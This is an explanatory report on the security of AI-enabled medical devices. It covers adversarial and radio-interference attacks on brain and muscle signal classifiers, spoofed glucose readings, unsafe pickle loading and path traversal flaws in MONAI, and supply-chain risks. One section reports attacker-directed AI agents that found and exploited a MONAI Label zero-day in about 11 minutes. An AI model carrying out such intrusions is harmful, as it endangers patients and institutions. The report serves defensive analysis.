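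In the second speller, every character flickers at its own rate, and the software looks for the same rhythm in the user's brain signal. The researchers tested the speller on recordings from the eight people, out of 35, for whom it normally worked best. For six of these people, the researchers could make it output any character they chose with 70% to 100% success. The attack worked less well for the other two.

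The second speller compared the brain signal with waves generated from a formula, without using a trained classifier. In another study from the review, Bian and colleagues misled this kind of speller almost every time by adding a simple repeating signal at the rate of the character they wanted. Devices without learned models can therefore also be vulnerable to misleading signals. A learned model has more complicated boundaries for an attacker to exploit, but a formula can be easier to work out.

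Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the model and could alter the data between the electrodes and the classifier. The attacker also had to add a different disturbance to each electrode's signal at the right moment. Wu and colleagues cite a demonstration of such access, in which researchers intercepted and altered the Bluetooth data from a consumer EEG headset. Proper authentication and encryption would block this route, but would not help against a false signal that entered before the device digitised the data.

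### Radio interference at the electrodes

The wires between an electrode and its amplifier can act as an antenna. Radio waves oscillate far too fast for a device that measures body signals to record them directly, but no amplifier is perfectly linear. Its output is approximately

$$A_1 x + A_2 x^2$$

where $x$ is the input and $A_2$ is small. If an attacker slowly varies the strength of a radio wave, the squared term turns those variations into a slow voltage. The device then digitises this voltage along with the real signal. Encrypting the data afterwards does not help, because the false signal is already in them.

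Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used this effect on three EEG devices: a research instrument, an open-source kit and a consumer headband. They could make a speller type any character, they crashed a drone, and they made a meditation program report meditation that was not happening. Unlike the attacker in the earlier speller study, theirs did not need access to the data stream. None of the three applications was a medical treatment.

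In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) studied the detection of epileptic seizures. They put EEG electrodes on a watermelon, which conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp, and transmitted interference from about a metre away. They recorded the resulting signal, scaled it to the size of real brain signals, and added it in software to a public set of EEG recordings. They assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the detection models.

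Without interference, the six models were right at least 96% of the time. Under noise in one of the brain's natural frequency bands, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 67%. Two of the models scored exactly 20%, the share of seizure recordings in the set, and their other scores show that they labelled everything a seizure. The researchers did the radio part of this experiment with physical equipment but simulated the attack on the models, and the result depends on how strongly they scaled the interference.

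Most of the errors were false alarms, which could still harm someone whose implant stimulates the brain when it detects a seizure. Wu and colleagues warn that an attack on such an implant could also quickly drain its battery. Making a detector miss real seizures seems to require more knowledge. Wu and colleagues describe a white-box study in which Aminifar calculated a small disturbance that made a model classify most seizures as normal activity. That attack was digital, so it does not show that the same is possible by radio.

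### The armband experiment

Muscle signals are hundreds of times stronger than EEG signals, so drowning them out takes a much more powerful transmitter. Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, tried to avoid this requirement by combining radio interference with an adversarial example. The target was the Myo, a consumer armband with eight electrodes, connected to a neural network that recognises seven gestures. The attacker had full knowledge of the network.

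Xie used the search in the formula above with two restrictions. The disturbance had to be the same for all eight electrodes, because radio waves reach them at roughly the same time. It also had to be a continuous signal that would work at any moment, because the attacker cannot know exactly when the wearer will move. To find such a signal, the method averaged the calculation over time. These restrictions address two of the practical problems in the speller attack. The table gives the results at a distance of one metre.

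| Interference | Gestures recognised correctly | Attacker's chosen gesture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | Not applicable |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed signal in the style of Brain-Hack | 71.2% | 5.4% |
| Signal calculated from the model | 58.3% | 25.2% |

Random noise alone accounted for about 23 of the 39.5 percentage points of lost accuracy, so more than half of the damage required no knowledge of the model. The fixed signal lowered accuracy only slightly more than noise did, which fits Xie's argument that methods for weak brain signals do not transfer well to muscle signals.

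Knowing the model helped the attacker most when the goal was to produce a particular gesture. The abstract gives the success rate as 25.6%, slightly higher than the table. The network misread 41.7% of gestures under this attack, so if the errors had been spread evenly across the six wrong gestures, each would have received about 7%. The chosen gesture came up nearly four times as often. Random noise produced it only 1.1% of the time, compared with about 4% for an even spread, so the network was not already prone to that mistake. The attack still failed about three times out of four, which makes it too unreliable for an attacker who wants to make someone drop a cup at a given moment.

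The effect weakened with distance. At the weakest of three transmitter settings, the network recognised 86.4% of gestures at three metres and 93.8% at five. With ten times the power, accuracy fell to 38.2% at one metre and about 72% at three, so three metres is not always a safe distance. Interference from behind the armband caused about half as many errors as interference from the front.

There are several reasons to doubt the exact percentages. The work is a single-author preprint, the experiments took place in a small room without obstructions, and Xie does not say how many people wore the armband. Some numbers are inconsistent. Accuracy at one metre is 58.3% at two different power settings, and the discussion gives the 39.5-point fall as if it were the remaining accuracy. The results table lists the fall from 97.8% to 75.2% under random noise as not statistically significant, which is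 hard to believe given the small reported variation. Xie acknowledges that the white-box assumption overstates the realistic threat and that the proposed defences, including shielding and adversarial training, are untested.

The armband also differs from a prosthetic hand, which has different wiring and keeps its electrodes inside a socket. The armband's unshielded wiring runs around the forearm and picks up radio waves. A hand could be more or less susceptible, and only a test would show which. A hand's controller may also smooth its decisions, as the Chicago arm does. Smoothing helps only against scattered errors, and the published figures do not show whether the errors were scattered or came in long runs. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on a real prosthesis. The two EEG studies make it plausible that radio interference can disturb EMG control, but they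 provide little evidence of how often it would do so on a commercial hand.

### False glucose readings

An attacker can also alter a reading after an uncompromised sensor has taken it. Elnawawy and colleagues tested such an attack on a system that predicts glucose levels. The patient wears a glucose sensor that sends readings over Bluetooth to a phone app, and a model forecasts the level 30 or 60 minutes ahead so that the app can recommend insulin. The maker of the commercial app they had in mind does not disclose its algorithm, so the researchers attacked a published neural network instead, using public data from six people with type 1 diabetes.

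The researchers assume an attacker who does not know the model's structure but can replace the sensor's readings and see the patient's meals and insulin doses on a compromised phone. The attacker tries to make the model predict high glucose when the real level is normal or low, so that the app recommends insulin the patient does not need. The researchers used a publicly available tool to search for false readings that would do this. They counted glucose as high above 125 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient and above 180 after a meal.

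The attack worked very well on some patients and less well on others:

| Real glucose level | Situation | Most resistant patient | Least resistant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The last two columns show how often the model wrongly predicted high glucose. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients have a richer history in the data, which makes the model for them harder to mislead. They did not test that explanation.

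The experiment mainly shows the danger of a sensor link that an attacker can alter, and it is weaker evidence about learned models than it first appears. The search tool could only use false readings between 125 and 499 for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal, so changing a real reading of 60 meant more than doubling it. A dosing formula written by an engineer would also recommend too much insulin if its sensor reported twice the real level. The learned model may even have helped a little, since it sometimes predicted a normal level despite the false readings.

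The researchers also did not carry out the Bluetooth step. They assumed it was possible because of known exploits, and their study involved no patients or pumps. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the automated insulin delivery systems then on the US market did not use machine learning, although some manufacturers may add it soon. The apps that do use it mostly advise a patient or doctor, who may notice that the advice makes no sense. But a patient at home may have no other reading to compare with a false one.

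Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 AI-enabled medical devices susceptible to false data of this kind. They looked for published attacks on each type of model and known weaknesses in the equipment that connects to it, but did not attack the devices themselves. For eight of the 15, they had to guess the type of model from the device's function. Their findings are a reasonable guide to where to test first.

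### What the signals reveal

An attacker can use their own learned model to extract information from the signals of someone else's device without altering anything. Darfoor and colleagues did this with forearm movement, and their adapted model distinguished four activities with an average accuracy of 83%. None of their volunteers wore a prosthesis, and the sensor sat on the skin just below the elbow, where it would move somewhat differently from one inside an artificial hand.

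The researchers also tried an attack without labelled examples, in which software grouped the recordings by similarity. Jogging formed a clear group, while walking partly overlapped with sitting and standing. The attacker then has to work out which activity each group represents. Darfoor and colleagues showed that a smartphone on the forearm produces similar groups, so an attacker could record each activity with a phone and compare the patterns.

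Accuracy would probably fall outside the laboratory, because four activities are much easier to tell apart than everything a person does in a day. An attacker would also have to get the data. Motorica's prosthetic arm sent its movement data to the cloud without encryption, which shows one way this could happen. Together, the two findings suggest that an attacker could steal movement data and use it to identify a user's activities, but nobody appears to have tested the whole attack on a prosthesis user.

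Darfoor and colleagues cite research in which muscle and movement data from a consumer armband helped to reveal passwords and PINs. They suggest that this might apply to users whose remaining forearm muscles tense as they type with a prosthetic hand. They also expect movement sensors in artificial legs to reveal a user's age from their gait, and they raise the possibility that a sensor fixed firmly to the body could pick up speech as vibration. These suggestions are extrapolations from phones, watches and other consumer devices.

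Similar concerns about brain signals are older. The Hacker News' *sensitive data in human brain* (2012) describes a study of 28 people who wore consumer EEG headsets. The researchers extracted hints about where the participants lived, which faces they recognised and what their bank card PINs were. The hints were only partial, and a victim might not cooperate as the participants did.

### Is a misleading input a vulnerability?

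If a stranger's transmitter can make a prosthetic hand close when its wearer wants to open it, that seems to fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. Regulators also treat this as a security problem. According to Mitra and colleagues' summary, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes evasion and data poisoning among the risks that attackers could exploit.

The argument against cataloguing these weaknesses as vulnerabilities is that the usual ways of handling vulnerabilities depend on a specific fault that can be fixed. An engineer corrects the faulty line of code and releases a new version, and anyone can then check which version a device has. A model that misreads unusual signals has no such line. Retraining may make it harder to mislead, but some input will probably still fool it. If that counts as a vulnerability, nearly every learned model has one for as long as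 it is in use, and a catalogue entry would not help anyone decide what to do.

In the experiments, vulnerability also depended on the user, not only the software. One attack on the speller worked against six of the eight users, and the glucose attack succeeded far more often with some patients than with others. A prosthetic hand also gets new weights at every calibration, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Two people with the same model of hand and the same software version could face quite different risks.

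I think it helps to separate how a false signal gets in from how the model responds to it. The glucose attack uses a Bluetooth link that accepts altered readings, which is an ordinary vulnerability with an ordinary repair, whatever kind of model is behind it. The radio attack uses a wire that picks up interference. Engineers can measure and reduce this weakness in the hardware design, but they cannot fix it with a software update. The model's tendency to make mistakes then determines how much harm a given amount of interference does. If an attacker has no way to deliver the signal, that tendency limits the model's reliability but is not a security flaw.

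This division has a weakness of its own, because two modest problems can combine into a serious one. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a phone that lets an attacker read data but not change them. That flaw looks minor when scored separately, but the attacker can use the patient's meals and insulin doses to choose false glucose readings that the model will accept. They argue that common risk assessment methods miss such combinations. For example, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a long-established engineering method, concentrates on failures of individual components and gives little insight into how a weakness in one affects the rest of the system.

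For weaknesses in the learned model, a test result would be more useful than a label of "vulnerable" or "fixed". A manufacturer could report, for example, how many gestures a prosthetic hand still recognises under a given strength of interference, and how much that number varies between wearers. Published evidence does not yet support such a report for any commercial prosthetic hand.

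## Open-source frameworks that many devices share

Other people wrote most of the software in the example hand. Much of this code is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change it. Other manufacturers build on the same projects, so one programming mistake can end up in products from unrelated companies.

### What a manufacturer borrows

| Layer | Examples | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
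| Real-time operating system | FreeRTOS, Zephyr | In the device |
| Radio software | Bluetooth code from a chip maker or an open project | In the device |
| Model runtime | TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime | In the device |
| Robot middleware | ROS | In robots and research wheelchairs whose makers build on it |
| Training toolkit | PyTorch, MONAI | On the manufacturer's computers, and sometimes on a hospital's or university's server |
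| Research library | LibEMG | In laboratories and prototypes |

Robot Operating System (ROS) is middleware, software that carries messages between programs. It lets a wheelchair's camera software send what it detects to the path planner, which sends commands to the motors.

LibEMG is a toolkit for controlling devices with muscle signals. Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024) used it to release the complete control system from their paper *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations*. Like the Chicago arm, the system classifies muscle signals in 200-millisecond windows using linear discriminant analysis, and a finger snap switches muscle control on and off. Twenty people tried it with a consumer armband while walking, typing and driving, and it ignored more than 99.9% of their unintended muscle activity. A company founded by researchers might well start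 from code like this, which would then move from a laboratory, where nobody is attacking it, into a product that strangers can reach by radio.

The toolkit used to train a prosthetic hand's model usually isn't installed on the hand, but an attacker who takes over the training computer can still alter the model's weights. The manufacturer then signs the altered model with the rest of the firmware, and the hand accepts it because the signature is genuine. In 2020, attackers used a similar route against SolarWinds, which makes network management software. They inserted their own code into the company's build process, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the resulting signed update.

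Some toolkits are also included in the product. A hospital server that analyses scans may load its models with the same functions the developers used during training, and so have the same flaws.

### How opening a file can run a program

Training a model can take days, so developers save the result to a file and load it later. The file for the model in the Chicago arm would need only a list of 165 numbers. Larger models have a structure as well as numbers, and many AI toolkits save both with pickle, a method built into the programming language Python.

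A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what the developer saved. These can include calls to Python functions, for example to create an empty table and fill it with weights. Python carries out the instructions as it reads the file, without checking that they relate to a model. An attacker can therefore write a file that starts a program of their choice, which runs with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. Inspecting the loaded model afterwards does not prevent the attack, because the program has already run.

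Developers use pickle because it can save nearly any Python object. A safer loader accepts only numbers and a short list of approved object types, and some newer formats cannot hold executable code. Both can fail on older files or unusual models, which tempts developers to keep the unsafe method as an option.

A related mistake is to extract a downloaded archive without checking the names of the files inside it. A name can include steps that lead out of the intended folder, so the archive can overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Security engineers call this path traversal. If the overwritten file is part of a program, this can also let the attacker run their own code.

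### MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging

The chip company NVIDIA founded MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI) with leading academic medical centres, according to NVIDIA's *Overview*. It has tools for every stage from labelling scans to training a model. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), 110 packages in Python's public software index depend on it. MONAI works on scans, so the maker of a prosthetic hand would have little use for it, but few medical AI toolkits have such a detailed public record of flaws.

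That record begins on 8 September 2025 with three entries, each scored 8.8. CVE-2025-58755 was a path traversal flaw. CVE-2025-58756 affected the loading of saved models. vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58756* (2025) describes code that loaded files safely in one place and unsafely in others. In CVE-2025-58757, MONAI automatically unpickled data entries whose names had a certain ending. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) lists every release up to 1.5.0 as affected, so the flaw had been in the public code for about five years.

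CVE-2025-58757 had no fix when it was published, but version 1.5.1 later repaired it, according to Mend.io's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025). The official description in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), still ends by stating that no fixed version was known at publication. A manufacturer who read only that description could conclude that there was no fix to install.

CVE-2026-21851, another path traversal flaw, was published in January 2026. A MONAI function that downloaded models from a private NVIDIA catalogue unpacked archives without checking the file names. NVD's *CVE-2026-21851* points out that similar MONAI functions already used a safe method. An attacker would have needed control of a private catalogue and a victim who downloaded from it, so the score of 5.3 seems fair.

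The next flaw showed that a fix named in an advisory may not exist. Auto3DSeg, the part of MONAI that automates the training of models for outlining organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans, loaded its saved work with pickle. An advisory of 7 April 2026, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026), named version 1.5.2 as the fix. A day later, Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting monai package* (2026) listed no fixed version.

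A follow-up advisory, in Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, confirmed Snyk's account by comparing dates. Nobody had changed the faulty file since July 2024, and version 1.5.2 came out in January 2026 with all three unsafe loading steps intact. The first advisory had mistakenly cited the January fix for path traversal, according to SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)*. Version 1.6.0, released in June, disabled the function by default.

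The mistake then entered the official catalogue, which gained seven MONAI entries on 27 September 2026. Two of them concern pickle loading in the same Auto3DSeg file and appear to be the April advisory and its correction. CVE-2026-100846 covers versions before 1.5.2, and CVE-2026-100843 covers versions before 1.6.0. Someone who checked only the first would still believe that version 1.5.2 was safe.

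The table follows this one kind of error, in which opening a file runs code, through the toolkit.

| Public since | What the user opens | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A saved model | CVE-2025-58756 | 1.5.1 |
| September 2025 | Data entries with a certain ending | CVE-2025-58757 | 1.5.1 |
| April 2026 | Saved Auto3DSeg work | CVE-2026-100846, CVE-2026-100843 | 1.6.0, after the false report about 1.5.2 |
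| September 2026 | Image data in a common numerical format | CVE-2026-100845 | 1.6.0 |
| September 2026 | Training data stored for reuse | CVE-2026-100841 | Not in 1.6.0 |
| October 2026 | Auto3DSeg work in the replacement format | CVE-2026-119578 | 1.6.1 |

### Why the error kept returning

MONAI's developers knew how to load files safely, but mostly repaired the places that somebody had reported. For example, the image reader behind CVE-2026-100845 had an unsafe setting hard-coded, so users could not turn it off, and MONAI chose this reader automatically for certain file types. One malicious file in a shared set of scans would have been enough to exploit the flaw. SecureLayer7's *MONAI NumpyReader Unsafe Deserialization via allow_pickle=True* notes that the project had already made other loading functions safe but had missed this one.

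The October flaw has a different cause. Version 1.6.0 disabled pickle in Auto3DSeg and added a function that saves the same work as plain text. Plain text cannot carry pickle instructions, but the new function could still run code from a maliciously prepared folder. The catalogue classifies this as a flaw that lets outside input choose which code a program uses. Changing the format did not solve that problem because saved work in Auto3DSeg includes a choice of algorithm as well as numbers, and the loader accepted the file's choice without checking it.

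Convenience also helps explain MONAI's vulnerabilities, and it has little to do with carelessness. Researchers constantly share models, scans and settings, and a toolkit that refuses unfamiliar files is annoying to use. Many of MONAI's functions therefore trusted the files they were given.

*MONAI — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a public list, has 18 entries up to 4 December 2026. Judging by their stated categories, 13 describe flaws that could let a file or a setting make MONAI run an attacker's code. Fourteen entries appeared after 26 September 2026. Some of those described flaws that developers had fixed months earlier, so the rise partly reflects delayed publication. It probably also reflects closer scrutiny, since one published flaw encourages people to look for others. The count is therefore poor evidence that MONAI is less secure than toolkits nobody has examined.

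### An attack on MONAI Label

MONAI Label, a separate program from the main toolkit, is a server on which research teams mark up scans and train models. Its storage function accepted a file name from the user without checking where the file would end up, the same mistake as in two of the earlier flaws. The server also required no login by default. The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, has a severity score of 9.8.

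Attackers found a flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program, before its developers did. In September 2026, an operator whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence gave a group of AI agents a list of university addresses in East Asia and told them to take control of a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated security testing. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), they went from exploring MONAI Label's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the flaw to gain full control of the server. Amazon could reconstruct the attack because the operator had left Cairn's control panel on the internet without a password.

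The agents were much less successful elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes 16 hours of failed attempts on a database server and more than 30,000 failed username and password combinations. Their success against MONAI Label depended on an easy mistake in an unprotected program.

The developers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October. On 21 November, The Hacker News reported that users still had no fixed version to install and that the latest release dated from 2024. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that version 0.8.6 came out the next day. For almost five weeks, anyone who read the source code could see the flaw, while ordinary users could only restrict access to their servers.

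None of the accounts mentions altered scans, labels or models, but someone with full control of such a server could change the labels and so poison the next model the team trained. Another flaw in MONAI Label, CVE-2026-48705, could let a crafted scan file crash the server or silently corrupt the model's output, according to its catalogue title.

### Research use and marketed devices

The known attack involved university servers, and most of the flaws affect people who train models or exchange files. The extent of MONAI's use in products is less clear. NVIDIA sells a supported version to hospitals and companies. In December 2024 it announced that Siemens Healthineers, a large maker of scanners, had adopted MONAI Deploy, a companion tool for running imaging models in clinics. MONAI code therefore probably runs in some hospitals, but this evidence does not show that any marketed device contains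 a flawed version.

The CVE entries list versions of MONAI but not the products built with it, so they don't help much in identifying affected devices. A manufacturer could also train a model with MONAI, convert it for another runtime and ship none of MONAI's code. Patients would then be safe from the loading flaws themselves, but not from a model that someone had altered during training.

### Runtimes, ROS and other AI libraries

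The runtimes inside small devices are less exposed to this kind of error. A TensorFlow Lite model file contains numbers and a list of mathematical operations from a largely fixed set, so it can't include an instruction to start a program. The runtime can still mishandle a malformed file. In September 2020, TensorFlow's developers fixed several flaws that let a crafted model file make TensorFlow Lite read or write outside its assigned memory, which can crash a device or sometimes give an attacker control.

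An attacker would first have to get such a file into the device. Calibrating the example hand changes numbers in the last layer but not the file's structure, and the hand accepts new models only in signed updates. A flaw in the runtime would matter much more in a device that accepted unsigned models from a phone.

Developers use the ONNX format to move models between toolkits. A model file could point to data outside its folder, a vulnerability recorded as CVE-2022-25882. ONNX's developers fixed it, but in 2024 a second entry, CVE-2024-27318, described a way around the fix.

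The developers of the first version of ROS meant it for robots on a trusted laboratory network, so any program that could reach a robot's coordinating software could read its sensors and send commands to its motors. Researchers at Brown University scanned the internet in 2017 and 2018 and found more than 100 such systems open to anyone. With the owners' permission, they remotely moved a robot in another university's laboratory. A wheelchair based on this version would need protection from the network around it, and support for the version ended in May 2025. ROS 2 can authenticate programs and encrypt their messages, but developers have to switch this on.

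Loading flaws much like MONAI's have turned up in libraries with far more users. The diffusers library from Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, has about seven million downloads a month. It had a check meant to stop unreviewed code from running when a user fetched a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the check and the loading happened at different moments, so an attacker could present different content to each. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library that let a downloaded file override the user's refusal to run its code.

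The security company Palo Alto Networks found the same flaw in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. The libraries built parts of a model from a description in the model file and ran whatever the description contained. According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, all three companies had fixed their code by the end of July 2025, and nobody had seen an attack by December. MONAI's October flaw looks very similar.

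### Malicious packages

An attacker can also publish harmful software under a trusted name instead of looking for a flaw. PyTorch, on which MONAI builds, was attacked this way at the end of December 2022. Its experimental daily version needed a package that PyTorch kept on its own servers. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to Python's public index, and the installation program installed the public copy instead. For about five days, people who installed the daily version on Linux also installed software that collected files and login keys from their computers. The stable version was unaffected. A careful device maker would not build a product on a daily version, but its engineers might try one on a computer that also holds product code.

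An even easier attack is to imitate a trusted repository. Infosecurity Magazine has reported on a malicious Hugging Face repository whose name imitated OpenAI's, and a developer can easily download such a repository by mistake.

Checking a download against a known fingerprint of the genuine file catches many substitutions. Before version 1.6.1, a flaw in MONAI's download code could let a file through without a proper check. MONAI had also downloaded one set of pre-trained weights over an unencrypted connection since version 0.4.0. Someone who controlled the network between the developer and the server could have replaced those weights with a malicious file.

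### Does open code make devices safer?

The usual arguments for open source are that many people can inspect the code, that repairs arrive quickly, and that everyone benefits from everyone else's testing. The false MONAI repair supports the first claim, because an outsider exposed it by comparing a public file's history with the release notes. This would not have been possible with a closed product, and WHILL's customers could not check the company's December 2025 update in this way.

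Open-source code can be inspected, but there is no guarantee that anyone does so. The flaw in MONAI's automatic unpickling had been in every release since the first. Repair times also vary. Hugging Face fixed diffusers 43 days after the first report, while MONAI users waited from April to June for a repair they had supposedly received in January.

The opposing argument is that openness concentrates risk, because many products may depend on a project with one or two maintainers, who may be unpaid. The best-known example is XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems. An attacker took advantage of the project's small team by helping its overworked maintainer for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and hid a backdoor in two of them in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins had become about half a second slower and, with the help of the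 open code, traced the cause before most systems had installed the bad version.

Paying for a framework can reduce this problem. NVIDIA's *Introduction*, an older page on its paid version of MONAI, lists security notifications as a feature that users of the free version do not get.

Attackers can also read an open-source framework's code and its fixes. A public fix shows what was wrong with older versions, which medical devices keep running for a long time because manufacturers have to test a change before shipping it. A project can fix a flaw within days while a prosthetic hand that uses its code stays vulnerable for years.

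### What changes when AI finds the flaws

AI systems that search for flaws challenge both arguments. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for careful security work. Old and widely read code is therefore not necessarily safe. AI systems also make inspection cheaper, so a project with two maintainers could now get reviews that only large companies used to be able to afford.

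Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, warned in its May 2026 bulletin *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* that models like Mythos also help attackers, by letting people without expertise carry out complex attacks. It expected Chinese companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The attack on MONAI Label four months later showed that AI agents can find and exploit an unknown flaw in medical software with little human direction. The attack does not show that Health-ISAC's prediction came true, because the flaw was simple and the reports do not name the model behind the agents.

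Closed code probably would not have protected the server much. The agents worked from the outside by exploring the interface of a running program, and the accounts of the attack do not mention them reading its source code. They may have known some of the code, since it is public, but a closed program with the same missing check and no login would have been open to the same approach.

Economics has also protected closed medical software, according to Medcrypt's *What an AI-Discovered Zero-Day Means for Medical Device Security* (2026). Finding a flaw in unusual code took a specialist a long time, and that time was better spent on software with millions of users. If AI makes the search quick, an obscure insulin pump or prosthesis loses this protection. Medcrypt sells security services to device makers and so has an interest in the warning, but the reasoning is sound. It applies at least as much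 to the manufacturer's own closed code as to the open components, because outsiders have had fewer chances to find flaws in the closed code.

Amazon's decoy systems, which record what attackers try, logged about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in common AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. Nearly half of the AI exploits recorded during the year targeted flaws published that same year. These figures count attempts on decoy internet servers, not successful break-ins or attacks on devices on people's bodies. Still, they mean that attacks on a training server can begin very soon after a flaw is published.

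Finding flaws has therefore become easier for both attackers and defenders, while fixing them has not sped up nearly as much. This favours open code where somebody is paid to maintain it and users can update quickly, as on a manufacturer's training computers. The advantage is much weaker inside a finished device. A prosthetic hand doesn't benefit from a new version of a runtime until the manufacturer has built it into the firmware and tested the result, and the wearer has installed the update.

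## How common components change the number of exposed devices

News reports about a flaw in a shared component usually give the number of devices that contain it, but the number of people at risk can be far smaller. A device is affected if it contains the flawed version of the component, and exposed if an attacker can also reach the flaw. A flaw in how the example hand's model runtime reads files would affect every hand but expose hardly any, because new models arrive only in signed updates.

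### Counting exposed devices

For a single flaw, the number of exposed devices is

$$E = \sum_i N_i \, c_i \, r_i$$

where $N_i$ is the number of units of product $i$ in use, $c_i$ is 1 if the product contains the flawed version and 0 if it doesn't, and $r_i$ is the share of units on which an attacker can reach the flaw. Leaving out $r_i$ gives the number of affected devices.

The table applies this to three invented products and a flaw in one company's Bluetooth chip, which freezes when it receives a malformed message.

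| Product | Units in use | Contains the flawed chip | Share reachable | Affected | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example hand | 2,000 | 1 | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Insulin pump | 60,000 | 1 | 5% | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Wheelchair | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72,000 | | | 62,000 | 5,000 |

The hand listens for new connections all the time. The pump does so only in pairing mode, which 5% of owners have left on. The wheelchair's radio is as open as the hand's, but its chip comes from another company. Although 62,000 devices are affected, an attacker could freeze only 5,000 of them.

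The three inputs come from different sources. The manufacturer knows how many units it sold, but not how many are still in use. Finding out whether a product contains the flawed version requires a parts list, and a product with several firmware versions needs a row for each. The reachable share is the hardest to find because it depends on the attacker and on settings that owners change. It would be zero in every row for an attacker on another continent, since this flaw can be exploited only by radio.

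### One shared component or ten separate ones

Suppose ten manufacturers each have 50,000 devices in use, and any component they could choose has a 10% chance each year of turning out to have a serious flaw. They could all use the same component, or each could use a different one.

Sharing a component makes the number of affected devices vary more but does not change the average. With one shared component, the expected number is 10% of 500,000, or 50,000 a year. With ten separate components, it is ten times 10% of 50,000, which is also 50,000. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is $500{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 150{,}000$ for the shared component and $50{,}000 \times \sqrt{10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or about 47,000, for the separate components.

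A shared component may also be safer, because ten manufacturers can pool their testing. The last column shows the results if pooled testing cuts the yearly chance of a flaw to 2%.

| | Ten separate components | One shared, 10% chance | One shared, 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number affected per year | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 47,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Chance of any flaw in a given year | 65% | 10% | 2% |
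| Chance that all 500,000 are affected in the same year | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |

If harm grows in proportion to the number of affected devices, only the average number affected matters, and sharing a component is better whenever it lowers the chance of a flaw. But harm can grow faster than that when repairs have to queue. Suppose owners must visit a clinic for the update, and all the clinics together can update 10,000 devices a week. A flaw in 50,000 devices takes five weeks to clear, so the average device waits two and a half weeks and the total exposure is 125,000 device-weeks. A flaw in 500,000 devices takes fifty weeks to clear, and the total exposure is 12.5 million device-weeks, a hundred times as much for ten times as many devices.

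The ten separate components produce about one flaw a year, leaving devices unrepaired for roughly 125,000 device-weeks a year if the repairs don't overlap. The shared component averages 1.25 million device-weeks a year if it has a 10% annual chance of a flaw. If testing removes four-fifths of the flaws, that chance falls to 2% and the average to 250,000, which is still about twice the total for the separate components. If owners can install the update at home on the day it appears, the queue disappears and the shared, better-tested component is clearly better.

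### Five flaws in real components

When a flaw is in one company's own product, the count of exposed devices can be quite precise because the company knows what it sold. For example, the recall of WHILL's Model C2 wheelchairs included an exact number of units, and the FDA reported in 2021 that about 1,200 Fresenius Kabi infusion pumps would need hardware changes. A component company sells to other manufacturers and may not know what they built, so estimates come from whoever has some data.

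The estimate for the URGENT/11 flaws comes from Armis (2019), and the one for the Axeda flaws comes from Forescout's *Access 7*. Both companies sell products that find vulnerable devices on networks. ASSET Group (2020), a team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, found the Bluetooth flaws called SweynTooth and counted the products that might have them. BlackBerry supplied the figure that journalists used for its QNX operating system, according to the business site Verdict. A CISA official made a rough estimate for Log4j in December 2021.

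| Flaws | Component | Estimate | Source of the estimate | Confirmed medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URGENT/11, 2019 | IPnet, networking software in several operating systems | More than 200 million devices | Armis | Products from five manufacturers, no total |
| SweynTooth, 2020 | Bluetooth software from seven chip companies | About 480 product listings | ASSET Group | None by the researchers |
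| QNX, 2021 | Memory function in an operating system | 195 million vehicles | BlackBerry | None named by the FDA or CISA |
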